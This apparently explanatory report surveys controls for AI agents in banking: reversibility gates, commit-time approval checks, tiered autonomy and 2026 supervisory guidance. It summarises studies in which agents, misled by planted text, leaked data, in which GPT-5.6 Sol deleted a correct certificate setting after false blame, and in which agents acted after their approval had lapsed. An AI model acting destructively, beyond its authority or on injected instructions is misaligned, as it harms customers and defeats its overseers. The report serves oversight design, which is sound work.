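2. **Check that recovery exists.** If the bank holds outgoing payments for an hour, the gate confirms that the hold is active before it applies a lower class. For a change to a customer's record, it confirms that the system has saved the old version. If the confirmation fails, the stricter class applies.
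3. **Ask or refuse.** Waghmare and Sufi's software asks a person to approve anything in R2, R3 or R4 by default. It leaves R0 and R1 to the permissions already in force.
4. **Log the decision.** The record includes the class, the rule that produced it, any exception the bank had made, and a reference to the saved version if there is one.

Waghmare and Sufi's classifier does not save the old version or test whether restoring it works, so the bank has to do both. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends the restoration test with a gate that searches for a series of actions that would undo the proposed one and scores it from 0 to 1. In the version tested, the gate vetoes the action if the score is below 0.80.

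The gate also needs a rule for when nobody answers a request for approval. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) gives every request a deadline based on how long the action stays reversible, and refuses the action if the deadline passes without an answer. Refusing a payment to a new recipient is usually safe, but it could harm the customer if the payment is their rent.

Besanson also ranks where a firm can put such a rule. An instruction in the agent's prompt is the weakest option, as PocketOS discovered. A rule inside the tool is much stronger, and a control outside the agent's process, such as a gateway that all payments pass through, is the strongest. A gate that covered only Cursor's listed tools might have missed a command sent directly to Railway. One of Railway's commands, which deletes stored files, no longer runs when an AI agent calls it.

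### 29 attacks and 1,904 requests for approval

Waghmare and Sufi tested their gate on 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, all by agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted misleading text. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could link 29 of those successes to a particular action. They then worked out where different rules would have paused the agent.

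| Rule | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Requests for approval in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| Reversibility gate that treats opening a web page as harmless | 18 | 1,891 |

The last row shows that the gate's whole advantage over the simple read/write rule comes from how it treats web pages. An agent can leak data by putting it into a web address and opening that address. So once an agent has read any data, the gate treats every call that could send data outside as R4, unless the bank has approved the destination. This rule depends on the agent's earlier steps, as do the rules that would catch the invoice email, and a bank could add it to a simpler gate.

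These figures also count pauses rather than prevented attacks, because nobody approved or refused anything in the replay. In the invoice experiment, people approved between a quarter and a half of unsafe requests.

The gate did not reduce interruptions. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval. The gate would have made about 1.6 requests per harmless run. At that rate, a bank whose agents performed 10,000 tasks a day would receive about 15,700 requests. If each took 33 seconds, roughly the time people needed with the best screen in the invoice experiment, reviewers would spend about 145 hours a day on them.

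### Disagreement over the classes

A gate depends on tools being classified correctly. Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to classify 536 tools on 20 servers that agents can connect to, putting 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and felt able to rate 148. His ratings matched the original class for only 75 of them (51%) and were stricter for 67 of the other 73.

The sample included 31 tools originally classed as R1, but Sufi put only two tools in that class. Across the whole sample, his ratings differed from the original classes partly because he made different assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could restore the earlier state. He left two tools unrated, both from the payments company Stripe, and one of them converts currency.

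The review suggests that two careful people at a bank could read the same definitions and put a payment tool in different classes. It does not establish which set of ratings is right. Sufi co-wrote the paper, and he approved an AI system's proposed ratings for 139 of the tools.

Relying on suppliers' own labels is also unsafe. Many tools come with labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". When Waghmare and Sufi used these labels to classify 481 tools, the results differed from their own classification for 118. For 20 tools, the labels would have let an action through that their own classification would have sent to a person.

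### Agents that "fix" correct work

The best evidence that a gate can reduce damage comes from an experiment in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026), which tested what agents do when someone wrongly blames them for a fault. In one task, a manager complains about a certificate setting that a website needs for secure connections. The agent should keep the setting and ask for evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement certificate, then deleted the setting and cut off secure access to the site.

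Something similar could happen at a bank if a customer insists that a correct payment went to the wrong account and the agent tries to put it right by paying again.

Mao and colleagues tried three safeguards with two models, each in four different agent programs.

| Safeguard | Runs in which the agent damaged correct work |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| A written rule that requires new evidence before undoing verified work | 13.2% |
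| A gate before irreversible actions | 11.9% |
| The same gate, active only when the agent shows signs of accepting false blame or ignoring evidence | 10.8% |

The gate blocked destructive actions until the agent cited new evidence or a user confirmed a second time, and it reduced damage by about 72%. The written rule reduced damage nearly as much, although a written rule had failed at PocketOS. A gate's advantage is that it can still block the action after the agent has accepted the false claim.

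All the accusations in the experiment were false, so it does not show how often the gate would delay a genuine repair. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that a gate could seriously interfere with legitimate work. They tried theirs with six models in three customer-service settings, and task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations. For one of the stronger models, the average score on retail tasks dropped from 0.38 to 0.17. The version they tested refused actions outright instead of asking for approval, which is unsuitable when a customer really does want to close an account.

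### Approvals that lapse before the payment goes out

Human approval creates another risk, because it may no longer be valid when the agent acts. Suppose a manager approves a €40,000 payment at 10:00, the fraud team withdraws the approval at 10:20, and the agent sends the payment at 10:30. If the gate checked the approval only at 10:00, the payment goes out without valid approval.

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found 17 published security flaws of this general kind, all since corrected, in three agent products: Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments the user could not see. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, one product would still run an approved script after someone had rewritten it.

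He proposes commit-time authorisation, which means checking the approval at the moment the action takes effect. For the €40,000 payment, the bank's payment system would check that:

- the approval is still in force,
- the facts behind it, such as the supplier's bank details, have not changed,
- any earlier steps it depends on are complete,
- the amount and recipient are exactly the ones the manager approved,
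- nobody has cancelled the task.

A single approval has to meet all of these conditions. Suppose a manager approves payment of an invoice to the supplier's bank account. The supplier then changes banks, and the manager approves payment to the new account but later withdraws that approval. The first approval is still in force. A system that checked each condition separately would find an approval in force and a document naming the new account, so it would pay the new account even though no valid approval covers that payment.

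Agents can't be relied on to notice such changes themselves. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the approval or a fact behind it changed partway through each of 36 runs per model, and the agents had instructions to act only while both still held. With no notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a timely notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Sonnet 5.5 in none. When the agents could look up the status themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in two runs, but Sonnet 5.5 still did so in 22.

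A service that checked authority as it made each change allowed no unauthorised changes, as designed. In speed tests, the extra check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

The check is harder when one system holds approvals and another sends payments. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval system issue a single-use reservation that covers only that exact payment and expires after a set time. If the reservation lasts five minutes and the manager withdraws the approval after one minute, the payment can still go out during the remaining four.

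### Reversible trades and an irreversible position

The main weakness of a reversibility gate, as with any per-action check, is that it assesses each action separately. A series of actions can be irreversible even when the agent could have undone each one.

Suppose a fund's trading agent buys 10,000 shares in a small company every day for 200 days, at $10 a share. The price falls steadily by 10 cents for every 100,000 shares the fund sells in a day, so selling one day's purchase would lower it by one cent. The fund would receive half a cent less per share on average, a loss of $50. The gate classifies each purchase as R2 because the fund can reverse it at a small, known cost.

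| Purchases so far | Shares held | Cost of undoing each purchase alone, added up | Cost of selling everything in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $50 | $50 |
| 20 | 200,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| 200 | 2,000,000 | $10,000 | $2,000,000 |

The cost of selling grows with the square of the holding, so a position 200 times as large costs 40,000 times as much to sell. The fund could lose less by selling slowly, but the price might fall in the meantime. A pre-approved budget for R2 actions would not help if it added up the $50 estimates, because it would record $10,000 when the real cost was $2 million.

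Kang and colleagues' score would not reveal the problem either. They rate a plan for undoing several actions by its weakest step, so a plan of 200 sales that each score 0.95 also scores 0.95.

Reversing several actions can also cost less than reversing only some of them. Zhai and colleagues assume that it never does, which may be reasonable for bookings but not for trading. If an agent buys shares and later sells them, reversing only the sale means buying the shares back, while reversing both trades requires no further trade because they already cancel out.

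Decisions about customers can build up in the same way. AI for FIs (2026), a newsletter for credit unions, distinguishes a loan refusal, which a lender can reverse after a second review, from leaked customer data, which it can't retrieve. A lender can reverse a single refusal this way if the review is quick. But if a fault leads an agent to refuse 10,000 people and each review takes an hour, the reviews will take 10,000 hours, and many of those customers will have borrowed elsewhere by then.

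### An undo that erases later work

Recovery can also do damage if someone has built on the agent's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then simulated a colleague editing the same file. In all eight tests, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work along with the agent's edit. A more careful method, which compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit, worked when the agent and the colleague had changed different paragraphs. When they had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

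They found the same problem in a database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table erased the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so the recovery would have passed a simple comparison with the original.

If an agent wrongly raises a bank customer's overdraft limit at 9:00 and the customer's salary arrives at 11:00, restoring the account from an 8:59 backup would remove the salary. The bank should reset only the overdraft limit, and only if it still has the value the agent gave it. If an employee has since changed the limit, a person should decide the correct value.

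PocketOS also had to be careful about this, because its customers had gone back to work on the three-month-old backup. Replacing it with the recovered database would have erased any bookings they had made in the meantime.

### A gate on the accumulated position

A gate could avoid the trading agent's problem by calculating what it would cost to undo the agent's whole position after the next action. For the fund, the calculation is:

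cost = ½ × *k* × (*q* + *o* + *x*)²

Here *q* is the number of shares the fund already holds, *o* is the number in purchase orders it has sent but not completed, and *x* is the number in the new order. The price impact *k* is the fall in price for each share sold, $0.000001 in the example. If the fund sets a limit of $20,000, the gate lets the first 20 purchases through. The 21st would raise the cost to $22,050, so the gate moves that order from R2 to R3 and refers it to the portfolio manager.

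This is a total limit on the cost of getting out, and like other total limits it has to cover every agent that trades for the fund. The gate should also let through sales that reduce the holding, because otherwise it could stop the fund from leaving a position that has become too large.

The cost can rise even when the agent does nothing. If other investors lose interest in the company and *k* doubles, selling the 200,000 shares will cost $40,000. A gate that runs only before new orders would not detect this, so the fund needs to repeat the calculation regularly.

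Besanson's design has a suitable place for an irreversibility gate. After each action, an automatic audit compares the system's state with its earlier state and can block the next step. In his simulation of a purchasing agent, an audit that slowed the agent down cut overshoots of a soft limit by 89.5% compared with a system that only checked rules before each action. He has not tested the design on real purchases or on trading.

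The fund would also have to estimate *k*, probably from ordinary trading days. If five funds each held 200,000 shares and all sold on the same day, they would lose $500,000 in total, or $100,000 each, while each fund's gate would have estimated a cost of $20,000.

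## Tiered autonomy, which matches an agent's freedom to the stakes

An irreversibility gate applies to one action at a time. A bank also has to decide how much freedom to give an agent overall, and tiered autonomy is one way to do this. The bank defines permission levels, from advice only to independent action, and assigns each agent a level according to what could go wrong and how much evidence there is that the agent can do the work.

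Han describes four levels of autonomy: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues use five, from L0 to L4. Their L0 roughly covers Han's first two levels, and their L1 covers the third. L2, L3 and L4 divide autonomous action by how wide the agent's limits are and how closely people watch it.

### A credit-limit agent on the ladder

Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle card customers' requests for higher credit limits. The table shows the agent moving up the Santander ladder. The levels and types of checking come from the paper, while the amounts and evidence are illustrative.

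| Level | What the agent may do | Who checks | Evidence for moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, supervised | Gather income and repayment data and suggest a limit | An employee reviews every suggestion and makes the change | Suggestions match experienced staff's decisions on past cases, including refusals |
| L1, assisted | Prepare a change with its reasoning, and make it after approval | An employee approves each change within a set time | A long clean record, and tests with forged payslips |
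| L2, monitored | Raise limits by up to £500 alone | Software monitors in real time and refers other requests to staff | Months of repayment data, with total new lending inside its limit |
| L3, delegated | Raise limits by up to £2,000 alone | Staff audit samples periodically | Results from a period of rising defaults |
| L4, autonomous | Set any limit that lending policy allows | Staff review exceptions and past decisions | None, as this is the top level |

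The Santander researchers reserve L4 for areas that a bank understands fully and where a catastrophe is unlikely. A credit-limit agent probably should not operate at L4, because it can affect thousands of borrowers and its mistakes take months to show up as missed repayments.

Consistent answers are weak evidence for promoting an agent to a higher tier of autonomy, because an agent that raised every customer's credit limit would also be perfectly consistent. In tests on real credit applications, Han found that a system could reproduce its decisions perfectly while no longer distinguishing between applicants.

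*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) defines another ladder, T0 to T4, based partly on who takes over when the agent cannot continue. Hsu is a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, but the paper is a working draft and not official guidance. At T3 the agent hands difficult cases to a person, and the draft identifies that handover as the source of risk. If the credit-limit agent refers 300 unusual requests at 5 p.m., the staff who receive them have to assess them from the beginning. At T4 the system must reach a safe state without help, which here could mean leaving every limit unchanged.

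The same number means different things on the two ladders. A T2 agent needs a person's approval for every material action, while an L2 agent acts alone within tight boundaries. A bank that interprets a supplier's "level 2" using the wrong ladder could accidentally remove an approval point.

### Why one number is too little

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call their five levels an executive simplification. They want the levels to be based on an authority profile, which rates an agent's permission on eight dimensions: execution autonomy, decision scope, materiality (how much is at stake), reversibility, oversight delay, external exposure, data sensitivity and how critical its tools are.

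Suppose the bank wants its agent to make small cuts to risky customers' limits overnight. The table lists five of the dimensions and the highest level of autonomy each would justify, using invented judgments.

| Dimension | The overnight cuts | Highest level justified |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality | At most £100 per customer | L4 |
| Decision scope | One product and a fixed formula | L3 |
| External exposure | Customers, and shops that take their cards | L3 |
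| Oversight delay | Staff see the changes the next morning | L3 |
| Reversibility | The bank can restore a limit, but not a payment that the card refused at 2 a.m. | L1 |

The average is 2.8, which rounds to L3. But a customer stranded without a hotel room is no better off because the sums are small. The researchers argue that low values on other factors should not offset serious ones such as irreversible actions, access to payments or effects on regulated customers. A simple way to apply this is to use the lowest level in the last column, which keeps the agent at L1, so an employee approves each cut.

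The profile leaves out how easily the bank can check whether a decision was right. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, combines this in a grid with how serious the consequences are and whether the action can be reversed. When the consequences are serious and independent checks are weak, people make the decision and AI only gathers and prepares information. When the consequences are serious but the checks are strong, the agent may also recommend or prepare the action, but a person still signs it off. An agent acts alone only when the stakes are low, the action is reversible and the checks are strong. The grid organises earlier research, and Sisodia has not tested it.

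### How many clean approvals are enough

Some advice makes promotion to greater autonomy almost automatic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests considering it for any type of action that users always approve. The Santander researchers would require a documented human decision, tests under stress, a way to reverse the change and an expiry date, plus independent validation where the stakes are material. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes setting a separate level of autonomy for each skill and barring agents from promoting themselves.

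Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate how long a clean record should be. If an agent fails in a share *ε* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of *N* successes in a row is (1 − *ε*)^*N*. To rule out a failure rate of *ε* with 95% confidence, the bank needs an *N* that makes this chance no more than 5%:

*N* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *ε*), rounded up

By this measure, an agent with ten clean approvals could still have a failure rate of 25.9%. The last column below assumes that a single rejection resets the count to zero and that the agent's true failure rate is the one in the first column.

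| Failure rate to rule out | Clean approvals in a row | Average number of reviews to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

The rule also has a weakness. An agent that fails 5% of the time will eventually produce 59 clean results in a row if the bank lets it keep trying, after an average of only 392 reviews (last column). The bank should therefore fix the length of the trial in advance or count every rejection.

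Taneja and Weber, whose company sells software of this kind, point out a harder problem. The record covers actions that a person reviewed, but promotion removes that review. The record also counts a bad action as clean if the reviewer misses it. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time and its reviewer approves 55% of the failures, as people with the shortest description did in the invoice experiment. The reviewer then correctly rejects only 4.5% of the agent's actions. If the reviewer never rejects a good action, the agent's chance of 29 clean approvals in a row is about 26%, compared with about 5% if the reviewer caught every failure.

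For the credit-limit agent, the bank could wait for repayment data, which does not depend on the reviewer's opinion. But it would still learn little about the customers the reviewer turned away.

### Expiry and automatic demotion

Evidence about an agent can go out of date without anyone at the bank changing anything. In an experiment with credit data, Han found that a routine model update moved one applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to cross the threshold for refusal. Han argues that a bank should reauthorise an agent whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence changes materially.

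Hsu and colleagues would give each claim about an agent's reliability an expiry date and a list of events that would cancel it sooner, such as a new model, extra tools, wider credentials or a weaker control. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that evidence of good analysis does not show that an agent is fit to act. A year of sound suggestions at L0 would therefore not justify letting the credit-limit agent change limits at L2.

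Demotion can be faster than promotion because waiting for proof keeps a possibly faulty agent running. *Soei* (2026) proposes demoting coding agents automatically when test or live results cross a threshold, for instance after a model upgrade. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also treat repeatedly reaching a limit as a warning. If the credit-limit agent suddenly proposes rises of exactly £500 all day, the bank could move it back to L1 before any rise exceeds the limit. A waiting period before the next promotion would stop the agent from moving back and forth between levels.

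When a bank changes an agent's autonomy level in a register, it also needs to change the agent's permissions. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioner's account of regulated finance, describes agents running on service accounts with far more permissions than any task required. If the bank lowers the credit-limit agent's level but leaves its credentials unchanged, the agent can still change limits without approval.

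### Clean records and growing totals

Even a very reliable agent will make mistakes if it acts often enough. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% has a 99.3% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions, and will average five. A bank that can tolerate only one failure a quarter has to work back from that limit to the failure rate it can accept.

Aggregate harm is more difficult because it can happen without any failures. Suppose the credit-limit agent reaches L2 after 59 error-free rises of up to £500 each, which together added at most £29,500 to what customers could borrow. The agent then makes 2,000 rises a day, adding as much as £1 million daily. If the board will accept £10 million of extra card lending this year, the agent could use that up in as little as ten days, even though every customer could afford their new limit.

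The agent needs a limit on the total at every level, because moving it back to L1 would not solve this. An employee who approves rises one at a time also checks each action separately, and several employees could approve the whole £10 million without any of them seeing the total. The agent's promotion trial should test what happens when it reaches that limit.

The authority profile can have the same flaw. The overnight cuts scored well on materiality because each was worth at most £100, but 50,000 of them would remove up to £5 million of credit from customers, perhaps just as a recession begins. The bank should rate the largest total the agent can reach before someone stops it.

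### A level for the whole workflow

Several low-level agents can together have more influence than any one agent's level suggests. Suppose one agent summarises a customer's finances, a second recommends a credit limit, and an employee approves it. Neither agent can change a limit, so the bank puts both at L0. If the first leaves existing car loans out of its summaries, the second will recommend limits that are too high, and the employee will see nothing wrong. Han describes a similar chain, in which one agent's summary drops a detail about income and a later agent cannot recover it.

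The number of agents matters too. Hsu and colleagues report BNY's statement that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one internal platform. They argue that profiles of individual agents would not show the platform's overall risk. For example, an overly broad credential template would affect every agent without appearing in any agent's profile.

They address this with a separate profile for the platform, which sets a maximum autonomy level that software enforces on every agent. If anyone finds a way past that maximum, the profiles of all the agents that rely on it become void. This would contain a shared fault, but it would not reveal whether permitted actions were adding up to too much lending.

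Before the bank gave a level to its whole credit-limit workflow, it would need:

- a list of every agent, copy, tool and employee that can influence a limit, including agents that only prepare information,
- a record of what passes between them and who may delegate to whom,
- an authority profile based on combined amounts, for each customer and for the whole portfolio,
- tests of the complete workflow, including a wrong summary at the start and a sudden rise in requests,
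- a named owner who can lower every agent's level at once,
- automatic demotion when a total or a population-level monitor crosses its threshold, even if each agent's record is clean.

The workflow's level should then cap the level of every agent in it. This would sometimes hold back an agent that works well, and staff would have to decide where one workflow ends and another begins. The credit-limit agent affects how much a customer can afford to repay on a mortgage, so a workflow that covered only credit cards would leave out part of the customer's debt.

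### The cost of asking a person

Keeping agents on the lower levels takes a lot of staff time. The replay by Waghmare and Sufi had 1.57 approval points per run, and decisions in the invoice experiment by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 33.2 seconds with the best screen. At those rates, 10,000 runs a day need about 145 hours of review, or about 24 reviewers if each can concentrate for six hours a day. This is only an illustration, because it combines two studies of different tasks. It also treats the median as an average, so the real total will be higher if a few decisions take several minutes.

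The shortest description would cut the time to about 71 hours, but people who saw it approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Tiers are a better way to save time because they remove approval points where little can go wrong. If nine-tenths of the runs were safe enough to skip approval, the rest would take 14.5 hours, which is work for two or three reviewers.

That saving creates a problem when the bank demotes its agents. If a faulty model update sends all 10,000 runs back to L1, three reviewers will have the work of 24. They will either fall far behind or approve requests without reading them. The bank should therefore plan to reduce the agents' workload as well as their freedom, for example by accepting only urgent requests until it finds the fault.

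Users who face too many approval requests may switch approval off. Zhong and colleagues linked 80 of the 290 reports they studied to automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

### Reviewers who lose practice

A credit analyst who only approves an agent's suggestions may gradually lose the ability to judge an application without them. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues want banks to measure reviewers' skills before automating the work. Reviewers would then handle a minimum number of cases themselves, do regular exercises on realistic applications and renew their qualification.

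Sisodia raises the same concern about new staff. Junior analysts learn by gathering data and drafting assessments, the tasks banks give to AI first. Their output may improve faster than their ability, and a bank could later run short of people able to supervise its agents. Both papers make a plausible case, but neither measures a loss of skill among bank reviewers.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers approve more as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their average approval rate rose from 30.5% to 36.6%. They also took longer to respond, possibly because requests had piled up, so the figures do not establish that they were paying less attention. The approval rate may also have risen because the code improved.

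An approval log may not show how much a person checked. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined code reviews at a financial technology start-up. One engineer there described having an agent review another agent's work, then checking the reviewing agent's findings. The platform recorded an ordinary approval. The paper points out that someone who checks only what an agent found may miss the same problems the agent missed.

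Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, a bank can't claim that people control an agent if the logs show that they approve its requests by reflex. The bank could test this more directly by mixing in requests it knows to be wrong and blocking any that reviewers approve. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, the bank can consider that rate alongside the agent's clean record. Asking reviewers to choose a credit limit before they see the agent's suggestion would also give them practice.

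### Why approval can still be worth it

Imperfect reviewers can still prevent expensive mistakes. In the invoice experiment, people using the best screen stopped about 76% of unsafe requests. If a reviewer costs £40 an hour, a 33-second decision costs about 37p. If an unsafe action would lose £500, review pays for itself when more than about one request in 1,000 is unsafe. For a £50,000 loss, that threshold falls to about one in 100,000.

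The calculation leaves out delays and the roughly 14% of legitimate requests that people refused in the experiment. Including them would raise both thresholds, perhaps by a lot for small credit-limit rises that customers are waiting for. The calculation supports spending reviewers' time on large or irreversible actions, and on promotions and changes to total limits, where one decision affects thousands of later ones.

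### Little evidence from banks

Banks appear cautious about full autonomy. Only 2% of AI uses in the 2024 UK survey were fully autonomous, according to Sisodia. Hsu and colleagues also cite DBS, where specialised agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. These accounts describe what firms have deployed, but do not establish whether matching autonomy to the stakes reduces losses.

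None of these papers reports a trial in which a bank compared tiered autonomy with another way of controlling its agents. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list such a trial as future work. They would compare similar areas of business with and without bounded authority, deliberately introduce faults, and measure how often and how badly the agents broke collective limits. They would also measure customer delays, staff workload and the number of agents the system restrained by mistake. A bank testing its own controls has a reason to find that they work, so the researchers want it to register the hypotheses in advance and let outside academics publish the results whatever they are.

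## What financial supervisors ask of banks in 2026

Financial supervisors published a lot about AI agents in 2026, but most of it creates no new duties for banks. The most specific controls apply to one action or one system at a time. A bank could adopt most of these controls and still have no limit on the combined effect of its agents' actions, even though some supervisors describe harm from combined actions as a risk.

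### The FSB's transaction threshold

The FSB's June draft set out 12 practices, and the one on human oversight comes closest to a limit in money. Where agents carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' funds, the FSB suggested that firms:

- require approval from one or two people for transactions "above a certain value",
- restrict agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment,
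- keep an audit trail of agents' transactions.

The threshold applies to each action separately, and the FSB gave no figure for it. The faulty refund agent, which pays out about €60 at a time, would never reach a €100 threshold. The bank could work out its total loss from the audit trail, but to prevent it, someone would have to add up the payments before the money left.

The FSB did discuss combined effects in its chapter on risks. It warned that several agents may interact in unexpected ways even without colluding, and that firms relying on the same models or data may act alike and worsen a market crisis. It also considered real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions impractical as the use of agents grows.

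Some of its suggestions go beyond single actions. Firms could test how agents interact before and after deployment, and look for signs that an agent is using more data than its task needs. They could also investigate reviewers who approve everything. But the section on human oversight does not suggest a cap on the sum of an agent's transactions.

The FSB published the final version on 15 October. PYMNTS describes four practices on governance across the organisation and eight on managing AI from inception to retirement, but does not report whether the final version kept the draft's transaction threshold. The FSB's work is non-binding under its charter, but Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) advised financial institutions to consider comparing their own governance with the draft.

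### JPMorgan Chase and "synthetic employees"

The draft also suggested that firms adapt their human-resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". JPMorgan Chase objected to this comparison in its *Response to Consultation*, dated 22 July. The bank accepted that some controls on agents resemble those on staff, but wanted firms to focus on being able to trace each action and hold someone accountable for it.

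The FSB dropped the comparison between agents and employees from its final report. According to PYMNTS, it warned instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The comparison would also have been a poor guide to the combined effect of agents' actions, because human-resources procedures deal with one employee at a time, while a bank can make ten copies of an agent overnight.

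Several of JPMorgan Chase's proposals would help with aggregate harm. The bank wants a human owner for agentic systems and workflows, and tests that cover the whole workflow as well as the underlying model. Firms would keep records showing who authorised an action, even after authority had passed through several agents. They would also check whether an agent avoids retries that compound an error. If a receipt is lost, for example, an agent that retries can make the same payment twice.

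The bank's advice on when an agent should stop and ask a person is narrower. The decision depends on the consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and external impact "of any given action". By that test, the fund's agent could have kept buying 10,000 shares a day, since undoing any one purchase would have cost only $50.

JPMorgan Chase says that many of these practices are new and that firms do not yet apply them uniformly. It describes its framework as preparation for more advanced agents.

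### US model-risk guidance that leaves out agents

On 17 April 2026, three US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, which covers how banks test and monitor the models they rely on. One of the agencies was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that generative and agentic AI models are "not within the scope" of the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also says that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

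De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues treat this guidance, which they cite by its Federal Reserve label, SR 26-2, as the current US reference point for model risk. They say it preserves the lesson that banks must manage risk across interacting models. Their overview of regulation does not mention that the guidance excludes agents.

The exclusion weakens the paper's case that US model-risk guidance supports its design. The guidance still covers conventional statistical models that score loan applicants, and it would probably cover the simple scoring formula in the paper's credit simulation. But the design is meant for workflows of AI agents, and the guidance excludes those built on generative models.

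The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reported that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were already asking about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches during routine examinations.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November, the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess AI, which the Trump administration now calls "Super Intelligence". Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards, and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners may still refer to it when they visit a bank.

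The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with permission to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the framework's four illustrative tiers. Tier 4, the lowest risk, covers systems that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1, the most critical, covers systems that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. The autonomy ladders are numbered the other way, with level 4 having the most freedom, so a bank that confused the two could put its weakest controls on its riskiest agents.

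National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* says that how much humans are involved should depend on an action's consequences, the system's autonomy and whether the bank can reverse the action. The OCC also wants reviewers to have the expertise, information, time and authority to refuse.

Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) confirms that the OCC considers the new framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems, while the model-risk principles in the April guidance apply to other models. An examiner reviewing an agent therefore has a list of considerations but no enforceable standard written for agents. Other rules still apply, such as the deadline for answering a customer who reports an error.

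According to Mayer Brown, the OCC also envisages an inventory that links each use of AI to its owner, supplier, permissions and monitoring. The hypothetical bank with three lending agents could complete an entry for each agent and still have nobody responsible for a customer's combined repayments, so it would also need an entry for the workflow as a whole.

The OCC also says that examiners may treat activity outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure, even if it looks reasonable. This would cover an agent that made a sensible share purchase without authority to trade. Aggregate harm is the opposite case, because every action is within the approved purpose and only the combined result is unreasonable.

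### Rate limits and circuit breakers

An AI system can do harm without a technical fault. National Law Review lists rate limits and circuit breakers among the OCC's suggested safeguards. A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given period. Of the controls that law firms describe in the framework, it is one of the closest to a total limit.

Suppose a bank wants to cap its refund agent's payouts at €20,000 a day, using only a rate limit and the existing limit of €100 per refund. Since every refund could be €100, it can allow at most 200 a day. But refunds average €60, so 200 of them would usually total about €12,000, which is what genuine refunds come to on a normal day. On a slightly busier day, some customers would have to wait even though about €8,000 of the €20,000 was unused.

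Although a cap on the sum is more precise, rate limits are better at catching a sudden burst, such as the millions of trades that Knight's router made from 212 orders.

A circuit breaker halts an agent when some measure crosses a threshold. If the bank measured the sum of all its agents' payments, the circuit breaker would act as a total limit. A circuit breaker based on failed payments would not stop the refund agent, because all of its payments succeed.

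Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) also advises banks to assess their exposure across shared suppliers and infrastructure. This could help a bank find, for example, ten of its agents that depend on one model, but the bank would not learn how many of its competitors use the same model.

### How far UK firms use agents

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in UK finance on 26 October 2026. Legal 500 reports that 86% of the 196 respondents used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, although the regulators had changed the scope of the questions and a different group of firms replied. The figures for agents come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey.

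Of those 105 firms, 80% (about 84) had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% (about two firms) reported agents with broad autonomy. In the 2024 survey, 2% of AI uses were fully autonomous, but because that survey counted uses instead of firms, the two results do not show that autonomy has stayed the same.

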